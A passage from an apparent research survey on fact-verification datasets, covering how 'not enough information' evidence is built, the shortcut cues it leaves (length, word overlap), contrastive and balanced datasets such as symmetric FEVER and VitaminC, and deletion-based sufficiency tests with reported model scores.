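| Claim and evidence | Random irrelevant | 0.237 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Evidence only | BM25 near-miss | 0.826 | 0.313 | 0.274 |
| Length and overlap | BM25 near-miss | 0.772 | 0.406 | 0.536 |

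The first row repeats the SciFact result, and here the placeholder-trained classifier also failed on random passages, so it had not even learned to detect irrelevance. In the second row, a classifier trained on near-misses did worse on near-misses than on placeholders, which were not in its training data, because near-misses are hard to tell from real evidence by counting words.

The last row is the most useful for interpreting other people's scores. A classifier given only the texts' lengths and overlap reached 0.406 on near-misses, slightly more than the one given every word. On this test, a model can therefore reach an NEI-F1 of about 0.4 on related evidence without reading it. These models are weak and can't show how a pretrained encoder would have done on FEVER, but they do establish that the placeholder cue exists there too.

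Verifying a HoVer claim requires facts from several articles, so Qiu and colleagues made NEI examples by removing one supporting fact. For the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in two named rugby competitions, a placeholder-trained model still gave "supported" a probability of 0.981 after a fact was removed.

| NEI evidence in training | NEI evidence in test | NEI-F1 | Recall | False-support rate |
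|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Placeholder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Placeholder | Missing fact | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.431 |
| Missing fact | Missing fact | 0.835 | 0.756 | 0.097 |
| Missing fact | Placeholder | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Training on the harder kind of evidence carried over to the easier kind, but not the reverse. This makes sense if a model that has learned to notice when one fact is missing also notices when the evidence field is empty. With 7,978 test examples, sampling error is negligible, but the labels are less certain because nobody checked that each removed fact was necessary. Removing a fact also shortens the evidence, so the 0.835 may be partly due to length.

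### One-sentence evidence

A test by Qiu and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They took insufficient passages from the same document as the evidence that settles the claim, so that neither topic nor source would reveal the label. Annotators checked 122 candidates and rejected four as not truly insufficient. Another four were valid but not hard, which left 114.

The placeholder-trained DeBERTa classified 89.8% of these passages as NEI, although real text on the right subject should be difficult for such a model. It classified none of the near-misses or cited passages as NEI. The table compares this model with DeBERTa models trained on the other families.

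| NEI evidence in training | Recall on NEI | False-support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.898 | 0.085 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.988 | 0.009 |

The results reverse the usual order. Models trained on each of the three easy families did well, and models trained on near-misses did worst, although near-misses are supposed to teach a model to reject related evidence.

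Length may explain these scores. The same-document passages are nearly all single sentences and average 24 tokens, compared with 217 for the checked examples from the two hard families. If placeholder training taught DeBERTa that short evidence means NEI, the model would accept long passages as evidence and reject these short ones. Position-biased training, whose NEI evidence averages 22 tokens, would teach that rule even more directly, and it produced perfect recall. Near-miss training would not teach the rule, because its NEI evidence was almost as long as the rest. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, since Qiu and colleagues did not vary length alone.

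The explanation fits the other encoders only loosely. After the same placeholder training, RoBERTa recognised 50.3% of the one-sentence cases and SciBERT none. In placeholder training, NEI examples have two tokens of evidence and the others have a couple of hundred, so the training doesn't determine how a model should label evidence of 24 tokens. DeBERTa apparently treated most single sentences as short enough to be NEI, while SciBERT may have learned to recognise the marker itself. The three models scored similarly on the placeholder and hard tests, so those scores could not have revealed that they had learned different rules.

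Low overlap with the claim could also explain the result. The single sentences contain 23% of the claim's words, compared with 48% for the longer hard passages, partly because a short text has room for fewer words. Low overlap would better explain why the model trained on cited passages still reached 98.8%, though it had never seen short NEI evidence. A simple classifier given length, sentence count and the two measures of overlap could tell the same-document examples from the other hard examples with 99.7% accuracy. Qiu and colleagues tried to compare subsets matched for length and coverage of the claim's words, but the subsets were too small to support a conclusion.

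### When a model calls everything NEI

High recall on insufficient evidence means little if the model also rejects sufficient evidence. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues paired each of the 114 claims with two passages, the insufficient one and another that settles the claim. These are the results for SciBERT and RoBERTa.

| Encoder | NEI evidence in training | Right verdict on sufficient evidence | NEI on insufficient evidence | Both right |
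|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT | Placeholder | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SciBERT | Random irrelevant | 0.556 | 0.216 | 0.140 |
| SciBERT | BM25 near-miss | 0.529 | 0.482 | 0.289 |
| SciBERT | Position-biased | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| RoBERTa | Placeholder | 0.401 | 0.503 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa | Random irrelevant | 0.091 | 0.956 | 0.079 |
| RoBERTa | BM25 near-miss | 0.135 | 0.763 | 0.050 |
| RoBERTa | Position-biased | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.009 |

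Both position-biased models found every NEI case but were almost never right about sufficient evidence, because they had essentially stopped giving verdicts on this test. RoBERTa trained on random passages was nearly as bad, although its NEI recall of 0.956 would look excellent if reported alone. SciBERT trained on placeholders did the opposite and gave a verdict every time. The highest share of claims for which any model got both passages right was 0.365, from SciBERT trained on cited passages.

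In the placeholder row, RoBERTa gets both passages right in 13.7% of pairs. The figure would be about 20% (0.401 × 0.503) if getting one passage right were independent of getting the other right. Either RoBERTa tended to give both passages the same kind of answer, or some training runs leaned towards NEI and others away from it. Neither looks like the behavior of a model that compares the claim with what the passage establishes.

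For DeBERTa, Qiu and colleagues report how much the probability of the correct verdict fell when the insufficient passage replaced the sufficient one:

Δ = P(correct verdict | claim, sufficient evidence) − P(correct verdict | claim, insufficient evidence)

A model that confidently distinguished sufficient from insufficient evidence would have a Δ close to 1. Placeholder-trained DeBERTa averaged 0.112, and the best of the five models, trained on random passages, averaged 0.124. The high recall of 0.898 therefore came with very little change in the model's predicted probabilities. The model most likely also gave the correct verdict a low probability when the evidence was sufficient.

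In one example from position-biased training, the claim is that certain clusters of receptors on T cells are required to form the immunologic synapse, the contact zone between a T cell and another cell. DeBERTa correctly answered NEI when the evidence was insufficient, with a probability of 0.998, but it also answered NEI when the evidence was sufficient, giving the correct verdict a probability of 0.001.

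This also fits the explanation that the model treats short evidence as insufficient. The sufficient passages in this test were presumably the sentences that annotators had marked, which are short too, so such a model would reject both members of the pair. The same placeholder-trained model never rejected the long hard passages, so it would be unlikely to reject sufficient evidence unless something about the form of the evidence had changed.

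Models trained on placeholders or random passages showed some sensitivity to content. The probability of the correct verdict fell in 73.7% of pairs after placeholder training and in 80.7% after random-passage training, compared with about half expected by chance. One model trained on random passages labelled a claim about cholesterol and gene expression "supported" with a probability of 0.594 when given the right evidence, and switched to NEI with a probability of 0.978 when the evidence no longer sufficed. After training on near-misses, however, the probability of the correct verdict fell in only 53.5% of pairs, hardly better than chance, so training on hard evidence of one form had not taught DeBERTa to judge sufficiency in another.

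### Reporting scores by construction family

Qiu and colleagues propose reporting every NEI score with the construction family of the examples it is based on. A benchmark would record where each example's evidence came from, how a script or person chose it, and whether anyone checked that it was insufficient. It would also record which examples share a claim, so that versions of one claim don't end up on both sides of a split. Before testing any models, researchers would measure length, overlap, sentence position and similar features to see which could reveal the label.

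The checklist also covers some easy scoring mistakes. Researchers should not report macro-F1 for a test with only NEI examples, because there are no supported or refuted examples to score. They should confirm that the model returned a prediction for every example, and they should not present a language model's judgement as human validation. Examples that nobody has checked, such as those from HoVer, count only as candidates for hard NEI.

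Separate scores would have revealed the problem with the placeholder-trained models, but not with the position-biased models on the same-document test, where NEI recall was perfect. Sufficient passages therefore need their own score. The families are also broad, with "hard NEI" including both long abstracts and single sentences. DeBERTa's recall after placeholder training was zero on one of these and 0.898 on the other.

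Someone choosing a verifier would also need to know which kinds of evidence it will receive in use. A search tool that always returns its five best matches never produces an empty field, so a perfect score on placeholders is irrelevant to a system that uses that tool. When the answer isn't there, the tool returns near-misses, and an average over all families could hide a complete failure on them.

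## Balanced and contrastive datasets

If the same claim appears equally often with each label, a model can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. Several groups have built datasets on this principle, mostly from contrastive pairs that keep the claim and change a detail of the evidence. Researchers have learned a good deal from these datasets about how models handle supported and refuted claims, but less about NEI, which many of the datasets leave out.

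### Four pairs from one

Schuster and colleagues made their symmetric test set from FEVER by hand. They took a claim with its evidence, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence supporting it. An annotator then wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence stating a contrary fact, in this case that Roth is American. Pairing each claim with the other claim's evidence gives two more pairs, which have the opposite label.

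| Claim | Sentence calling Roth English | Sentence calling Roth American |
|---|---|---|
| Roth is an English actor | Supported (the original pair) | Refuted |
| Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

As with VitaminC's real claims, a classifier that sees only the claim can't do better than 50%. Here it labels exactly one pair per row correctly, whatever cues the claims contain. The same holds for a classifier that sees only the evidence, because each evidence sentence also appears once with each label.

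The set has 956 pairs, made from 99 supported and 140 refuted originals. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. The table gives percentage accuracy for three models trained on FEVER. NSMN is based on ESIM, an older sentence-pair classifier.

| Model | FEVER, supported and refuted claims | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
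| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

Scores just under 60% are probably better than they look against the 50% baseline, because that baseline applies to all four pairs and the scores seem to cover only the three new ones. Two of those three have the opposite label from the original, so a classifier that ignored the evidence and got the original right would get only one of the three right. Schuster and colleagues chose originals that NSMN had labelled correctly, so NSMN would have scored about 33% on the new pairs if it had relied on the claim alone. Its accuracy over all four pairs works out at 69%.

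NSMN was therefore using the evidence, though much less reliably than its FEVER score suggested. It is also hard to attribute the whole drop to claim wording. Many of the new sentences contradict real-world facts, such as one that calls Telemundo an English-language network, and BERT may have relied less on them because its pretraining text included Wikipedia.

The symmetric set has no NEI pairs because Schuster and colleagues considered them "easy to generate". That is true of irrelevant evidence, since any claim can be paired with an unrelated sentence, but not of hard NEI, where about one in nine of the candidates that Qiu and colleagues checked were not valid NEI examples. The method also has no obvious place for a third label, because stating the contrary fact turns "supported" into "refuted", not NEI.

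### Two remedies and what they cost

Schuster and colleagues thought a symmetric training set would be too expensive to write, so they changed how much each existing training example counts. Example i gets a weight of 1 + αᵢ, with αᵢ positive. The bias of a phrase wⱼ towards label c is the weighted share of the claims containing it that have that label:

bⱼᶜ = Σᵢ I[wⱼ in claim i] (1 + αᵢ) I[yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ I[wⱼ in claim i] (1 + αᵢ)

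Here I[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They choose the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max_c bⱼᶜ + λ‖α‖₂

The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then minimizes the weighted loss Σᵢ (1 + αᵢ) L(xᵢ, yᵢ).

If 83 of 100 claims containing "did not" are refuted and keep a weight of 1, the other 17 each need a weight of almost 10 to bring the refuted share down to a third. But a claim contains many phrases and has only one weight, so the result is a compromise. It worked well for the strongest cues, with the refuted share for "did not" falling from 0.83 to 0.35.

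On the generated pairs, re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the generated pairs and lost 4.8 on FEVER. Some loss on FEVER is expected because the same cues help on its development set. The small gain is more surprising, since re-weighting made the most predictive phrases nearly useless as cues. BERT still scored 23 points lower on the generated pairs than on FEVER, so the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as combinations of weaker cues or facts remembered from pretraining.

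Thorne and Vlachos instead took models already trained on FEVER and trained them further on about 700 symmetric pairs. Such fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the original training. Fᵢᵢ, taken from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to that parameter. Parameters that matter a lot for FEVER are therefore expensive to move, and the others can change almost freely. Setting every Fᵢᵢ to 1 gives ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises all changes equally.

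| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs merged | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuned on symmetric pairs | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuned with L2 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

BERT starts from a higher score here than in the earlier table. Thorne and Vlachos used a larger release of the set, which probably includes the original pairs.

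EWC roughly halves the loss on FEVER but lowers the gain on the symmetric pairs by one or two points. With RoBERTa, though, merging the data gained almost nine points on the symmetric pairs and lost nothing on FEVER. EWC gained another 2.6 points on the symmetric pairs but lost three on FEVER. The case for EWC is stronger with BERT, which gained much less from merging.

Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to the absence of NEI from the fine-tuning data, which consists of hundreds of pairs all labelled supported or refuted. In a parallel experiment on language inference, they fine-tuned ESIM only on contradictions. Without EWC, it learned to answer "contradiction" every time, and its accuracy on the original task fell almost to chance.

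The FEVER scores aren't broken down by label. If BERT's entire drop in score came from NEI claims, which make up a third of FEVER's test set, its recall on that label fell by about 24 points after plain fine-tuning and 14 with EWC. The true figures may be smaller, but fine-tuning to reduce claim bias could well have made the model worse at abstaining, and testing on the symmetric set could not have revealed this.

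### Pairs from Wikipedia's edit history

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, by Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, uses Wikipedia revisions as a source of contrasting evidence that takes less work to collect. When Wikipedia's editors correct or update a fact, the old and new sentences are nearly identical but state different things. To build the VitaminC dataset, a classifier picked out likely cases from about 200 million revisions, and annotators judged that 107,056 of the 304,671 they examined had changed a fact.

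For each edited sentence, an annotator wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new version refutes, and another claim for which the reverse holds. For example, one article said that spayed animals tend to gain weight, until an editor changed it to call the weight gain a superstition. The two claims are that spayed animals gain weight and that the weight gain is a myth.

The NEI label applies when the two versions don't contradict each other, usually because the edit only added or removed a detail. One training example pairs the claim that the footballer John Stones won both the Premier League and the EFL Cup in 2018 with a sentence that mentions only the Premier League. This is a hard NEI case because the evidence is about the right person and year and confirms half the claim. Atanasova and colleagues later produced similar cases automatically by deleting details from evidence.

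About 69,000 (21%) of VitaminC's 325,724 pairs from real revisions are NEI. Another 163,180 pairs come from FEVER claims for which annotators rewrote the evidence, as in the symmetric set, and none of those are NEI. The evidence in the real NEI pairs may contain a cue. When an edit only adds a fact, the version without that fact is the NEI evidence, and it will tend to be shorter and share fewer words with the claim than the version that supports it. VitaminC's claim-only score of 50% doesn't measure such a cue, because it is computed without the evidence.

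The next table shows percentage accuracy for ALBERT-xlarge, the larger of the two ALBERT models that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested. The adversarial set contains claims that competitors in a shared task wrote to fool FEVER-trained models. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims on which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence.

| Training data | VitaminC, real | FEVER | Adversarial | Symmetric | Changed verdict |
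|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 58.6 | 96.5 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 64.6 |
| VitaminC | 88.6 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| Both | 88.9 | 96.1 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 90.9 |

Training on both datasets barely lowers performance on FEVER and improves it everywhere else. The gain on changed verdicts was even larger for the smaller ALBERT, from 56% to 86%. Trained only on FEVER, the larger model reached 87.1% on the symmetric test set, compared with 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa in Thorne and Vlachos's experiments. The test conditions may differ somewhat, but stronger encoders seem to rely less on the claim even without special training.

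These datasets showed that a model could score high on FEVER without having learned to check claims against evidence. They also showed that contrastive training partly fixed this by making models much more responsive to changes in the evidence. But the adversarial set, the symmetric set and the contrasting evidence for FEVER claims have no NEI examples. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also used only supported and refuted examples when they varied the ratio of VitaminC to FEVER in a training set of fixed size.

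Only the first two columns include NEI, and neither shows it separately. The FEVER-trained model scored 58.6% on the real pairs but 84.2% on the rewritten ones. This gap may be due to NEI, which only the real pairs include. It may equally be due to numbers, which are the subject of about half the real claims and a tenth of the rewritten ones. The model trained only on VitaminC scored about 20 points lower on FEVER than one trained on FEVER. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay used random sentences from a related article as NEI evidence for FEVER, so a different kind of NEI evidence could also explain part of that loss.

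### A balanced grid with three labels

A small balanced dataset that includes NEI is easy to construct. For example, it could use an invented film with one director and one release year, two contrary claims about the director, two about the year, and four evidence sentences, one matching each claim.

| Claim | "Ruiz directed it" | "Berg directed it" | "It came out in 1998" | "It came out in 2003" |
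|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz directed the film | Supported | Refuted | NEI | NEI |
| Berg directed the film | Refuted | Supported | NEI | NEI |
| The film came out in 1998 | NEI | NEI | Supported | Refuted |
| The film came out in 2003 | NEI | NEI | Refuted | Supported |

Each row and each column has one supported, one refuted and two NEI labels. A classifier that sees only the claim or only the sentence can be right at most half the time, which it achieves by always answering NEI. If equal label counts are preferred, dropping one NEI cell from every row and column leaves 12 pairs, four with each label, and a baseline accuracy of one third.

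Yet a very simple rule finds every NEI pair. The evidence is sufficient if the claim and the sentence are both about the director or both about the release year, and insufficient otherwise. This rule has an NEI-F1 of 1 and a false-support rate of 0. Applying it only requires looking for the words "directed" and "came out", regardless of which director or year either text names. With an added check for whether the name or year matches, the rule labels every pair in the grid correctly.

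The rule correctly treats evidence about a release year as insufficient for a claim about a director. But it would fail on a sentence saying that the studio first offered Ruiz the job of directing. That sentence is about the right film, person and role, but it doesn't establish who directed the film. A model that had learned only to match topics would score perfectly on the grid, yet it would call this evidence sufficient and perhaps answer "supported".

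The grid can include harder cases and stay balanced. For example, we can add two claims, that the studio first offered the job to Ruiz and that it first offered it to Berg, along with the two matching sentences. Every claim and sentence now has one supported, one refuted and four NEI labels. A rule that looks for any mention of directing misses 8 of the 24 NEI pairs, so its recall falls to 0.67. The two grids are equally balanced, and the larger one is a better test only because its designer chose to include near-misses.

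Balancing a dataset removes cues within a single text but not cues in the relation between two texts. Symmetric FEVER still has a faint relational cue. A pair keeps the original label when its claim and evidence sentence both come from FEVER or both come from the symmetric set's annotators, and 140 of the 239 original pairs are refuted. A program that could distinguish the two sources would be right 58.6% of the time if it answered "refuted" when the sources match and "supported" when they differ. Models trained only on FEVER could not learn this rule, but models fine-tuned on symmetric pairs might if those pairs had the same imbalance.

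### What balancing leaves behind

Large datasets are rarely as even as the grid. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language understanding task no single word should predict the label, and that any word that does is an artifact. They test each word with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that have a given label and p₀ is the share expected by chance, a third when there are three balanced labels. If 36% of a word's occurrences are neutral, z is about 0.6 after 100 occurrences and 5.7 after 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore doesn't dilute a slight bias. It makes the bias statistically clearer.

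In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the purpose clauses that crowd workers added to neutral hypotheses. Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained ALBERT model single-word inputs. On average, it assigned the neutral label a probability 7.9 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. The effect may differ in full sentences because one-word inputs are unnatural, but the result suggests that models pick up biases too slight to appear on a list of giveaway phrases.

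Gardner and colleagues also worked out when small edits to existing examples remove such biases. Under strong independence assumptions, this in practice requires edits to change the label about half the time, whichever word is involved. Edited yes-or-no questions from one dataset came close, with a median of 43%, and most of their words no longer predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals. One likely reason is that an editor who turns a positive review into a negative one replaces "amazing" with "awful", and both words still predict the label. VitaminC's edits also always change the label, but each claim stays the same and appears with both versions of the evidence, so the claim's words alone don't predict the label.

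Even when every word is balanced across labels, combinations of words can still predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases and then misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every two-word phrase as well would remove that shortcut, but extending the balancing to longer and longer phrases, up to whole texts, would leave the model nothing to learn from.

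Balancing reaches its limit early in fact verification because the label applies to the pair of claim and evidence. A dataset that also balanced the pairings would contain no information about sufficiency. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend less balancing and more work on models that recognise when the context is insufficient and abstain. However, training a model to do this usually requires NEI examples, which have their own pairing cues.

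Word overlap is the most familiar pairing cue, and some evidence suggests that balancing doesn't remove it from models. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares overlap with punctuation, which has no bearing on the label. After models were trained on balanced data, punctuation was harder to recover from their internal representations, but overlap was as easy to recover as before or easier. The paper's explanation is that overlap contributes to the right answer in combination with other features. A model may therefore need to represent overlap, so the finding doesn't show that the model uses it as a shortcut.

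Chen, Hua and Xiao measured pairing cues in real data for *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. They took questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages, and made the evidence insufficient by replacing a needed passage with a distractor. They counted how often each cue ranked the sufficient set above the insufficient one for the same question, with 0.5 as chance. The question alone and the number of passages both scored 0.500, because replacing a passage changes neither. But the replacement passage usually contained fewer of the question's important words than the one it replaced, and a simple measure of this scored 0.941.

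Adding the same 20 passages to both sides hid that cue, and the cue's score fell to 0.510. A classifier that saw only the passages still scored 0.743, down from 0.763. The sentences in the grid serve equally often as sufficient and insufficient evidence, but the distractors don't, so the evidence alone can reveal the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao also tested their own scorer, which reads the question and the passages, on only the 771 pairs in which both sides had equal word coverage. It ranked 77.6% of these correctly, so it was detecting something besides word coverage.

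### Newer sets, with and without the third label

Many recent contrastive sets still have only two labels. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) selects VitaminC pairs that differ by a number and keeps only true and false claims, leaving 5,227 contrastive pairs in its test set. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judge scientific claims against a table or figure and a modified version of it, often with a single cell or legend entry changed. All the labels are "supported" or "refuted".

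The competition's scoring would suit NEI well, though. Its pair accuracy counts a claim as correct only if the system labels both versions correctly. A claim-only classifier scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on pair accuracy. If a third version left the claim open, a model that always answers NEI would also score zero under the same rule.

The sets that do include NEI differ in how close its evidence comes to settling the claim. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) contains 505 claims that a figure in a scientific paper supports, along with an altered version of each that the figure contradicts. Its neutral cases pair claims with a different figure from the same paper. This resembles the first grid, since a model can usually identify a neutral case by noticing that the figure is about something else. The two best models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, recognised 79% and 76% of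 the neutral cases, but only 61% and 57% of the contradictions. GPT-4o, an older model, recognised 46% of the neutral cases when it answered directly and 61% when it reasoned first, so even a mismatched figure was not always easy to spot.

*FactNet* (2026) varies the claim instead. A program fills sentence templates with facts from a fixed snapshot of a knowledge base. It makes a refuted claim by inserting a value that conflicts with a recorded one, and an NEI claim by inserting a value of the right type that the snapshot neither supports nor contradicts. Because both kinds of claim use the same templates, their phrasing should reveal little about the label. The inserted values could still reveal it if they are less plausible in NEI claims than in refuted ones.

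Near-misses are much harder to judge. *SIN-Bench* (2026) asks models to judge whether passages and figures from a scientific paper establish an answer. In its hard negatives, the answer is correct but the evidence for it is insufficient or ambiguous. Accuracy on these was 41.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 20.8% for GPT-5, all models from 2025, and far higher on clearly irrelevant evidence. Some of the ambiguous cases may be sufficient, since they entered the set by failing an agreement check, so the true scores could be somewhat higher. A correct answer may also lead a model to approve evidence that doesn't establish it, and a dataset in which every unsupported answer is false can't test for this.

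## Removing a needed piece of evidence

A search result that doesn't settle a claim differs in many ways from evidence that does. A more direct test of sufficiency is to delete only the fact that settles the claim, leave the claim and the rest of the evidence unchanged, and check whether the model's verdict changes to NEI.

One example is the claim that by 9 April 2020, fewer than 9,000 people in the UK who had tested positive for COVID-19 had died. The evidence gives 65,077 confirmed cases and 8,958 deaths. Without the number 8,958, the evidence shows only that some people with confirmed infections had died. Human annotators judged this insufficient, and one of three models answered NEI, while the other two still answered "supported".

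### Deleting phrases and sentences

The example comes from Atanasova and colleagues, who ran this test on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They deleted prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers such as adjectives, adverbs, numbers and dates, because a sentence can lose these and still be grammatical. In FEVER and HoVer, where the evidence can have several sentences, they also deleted whole sentences. They didn't replace words, because a new word could itself influence the model, making it unclear what had changed the verdict.

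The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each dataset and kept only claims that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence. After the deletions, the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from three groups: those all the models still classified as having sufficient evidence, those all the models classified as having insufficient evidence, and those on which the models' classifications differed. Three crowd workers then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. The resulting test set is called SufficientFacts.

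The workers' agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for FEVER's labels and 0.63 for HoVer's. The task's presentation may have helped. According to the *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022), workers saw the deleted words in red and decided whether they were irrelevant, repeated elsewhere or necessary. The models had to notice that something was missing, which is harder than judging whether a marked phrase matters.

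| Models' predictions after the deletion | People: still enough | People: not enough |
|---|---|---|
| All three find the evidence sufficient | 570 | 430 |
| The models disagree | 177 | 823 |
| All three find it insufficient | 28 | 972 |

People almost always agreed when all three models labelled the evidence insufficient, but they disagreed in 430 of 1,000 cases when all three labelled it sufficient. So when all three models were wrong together, they had usually labelled insufficient evidence as sufficient. These figures are not general error rates, because the three groups of cases are the same size by design.

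The figure of 430 also combines very different rates for phrase and sentence deletions. All three models accepted insufficient evidence in 155 of 600 cases (26%) after a phrase was deleted, but in 275 of 400 (69%) after a whole sentence was deleted. HoVer's sentence deletions had the highest rate, at 156 of 200. The models often failed to detect that one of the several facts behind a HoVer claim was missing. For HoVer, "insufficient" here means the merged label "not supported".

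Detection also depended on the kind of phrase deleted. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by deleted dates but only 21% of those left by deleted adverbs. One claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still confirms that he revised the screenplay, and a model can easily miss the difference. A missing date is probably more conspicuous because nothing in the evidence matches the date in the claim.

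ALBERT was the best of the three encoders at recognising insufficient evidence and the worst at recognising evidence that was still sufficient. BERT showed the opposite pattern. The two may therefore differ at least partly in how readily they answer NEI, rather than in how well they judge sufficiency.

To see whether the models were relying on the claim alone, Atanasova and colleagues also withheld all the evidence. On HoVer, BERT still answered "supported" for 36% of the claims, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave a verdict for fewer than 4%. The low figures may only mean that the models recognised an empty evidence field.

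World knowledge does not easily explain one of BERT's errors. The claim is that Celine Dion's album *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records, and the full evidence names Columbia Records, so the correct label was "refuted". With "by Columbia Records" deleted, the evidence states only that the album "was originally released on 2 April 1990", and BERT's prediction changed from "refuted" to "supported". Nothing in the remaining text favours Atlantic, but it shares the album's name and the words "originally released" with the claim.

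### Training on deletions

Atanasova and colleagues then used deletion to make training data, without any new human labels. For each supported or refuted training claim, the procedure has four steps:

1. Delete a phrase or sentence from the evidence.
2. Ask the other two models about the result. When BERT is the model in training, for example, the deletion becomes an NEI example only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both find the remaining evidence insufficient.
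3. Find the sentence in the same document that shares the most words with the claim, and append it to the original evidence. This distractor doesn't change what the evidence establishes, so the example keeps its label.
4. Use the distractor on its own as another NEI example.

The third step should make a model less likely to answer NEI whenever the input contains irrelevant text, and the fourth should make it less likely to treat shared words as support. For HoVer, the insufficient examples get the label "not supported".

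The simplest use of these examples is to add them to the training set. The alternative is contrastive learning, which changes the model's internal representation of each example. Let e be the representation of the claim with its original evidence, e⁺ the one with the distractor appended and eₖ⁻ the insufficient ones. Alongside the usual training on labels, the method tries to increase

log σ(s(e, e⁺)) + Σₖ log σ(1 − s(e, eₖ⁻))

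where s is cosine similarity, adjusted by a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The first term brings the two sufficient versions closer together, and the second pushes the insufficient versions away.

The table gives macro-F1 on SufficientFacts, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | With contrastive learning | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
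| FEVER | BERT | 59.51 | 65.79 | 67.18 |
| FEVER | RoBERTa | 59.10 | 67.98 | 69.58 |
| FEVER | ALBERT | 63.00 | 70.83 | 68.56 |
| HoVer | BERT | 58.15 | 74.91 | 74.98 |
| HoVer | RoBERTa | 64.81 | 75.41 | 77.14 |
| HoVer | ALBERT | 66.28 | 72.83 | 76.12 |
| VitaminC | BERT | 58.51 | 62.34 | 72.93 |
| VitaminC | RoBERTa | 69.07 | 72.18 | 75.79 |
| VitaminC | ALBERT | 66.57 | 68.13 | 75.13 |

Every model improved, and simply adding the examples usually worked better than contrastive learning. The largest gain in the paper's table is 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer, but the abstract gives it as 17.8. A majority vote of the three ordinary models scored 65.88 on HoVer, so BERT gained more than it could have by copying that vote.

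About three quarters of the cases in SufficientFacts have insufficient evidence, so a model could gain there by answering NEI more often. That can't be the whole explanation, since scores on the datasets' original test sets also rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points with added examples. The gains on SufficientFacts were much larger, at 5.6 to 16.8 points. The models had less room to improve on the original tests, where they already scored between 77 and 89, and those tests may contain few cases in which a single detail is missing.

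The results with evidence borrowed from another claim were less consistent. On FEVER, the added examples raised the share of borrowed evidence that RoBERTa labelled NEI from 81.9% to 94.7%. On VitaminC, ALBERT's share fell from 80.7% to 75.7%, although its score on SufficientFacts, which tests whether models detect deleted evidence, had risen by more than eight points.

### Taking one fact out of a multi-hop question

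Multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage, are well suited to removal tests because their datasets record which passages are necessary. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) used HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them needed. In one example, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. A model can answer "India" without using the first paragraph if no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent.

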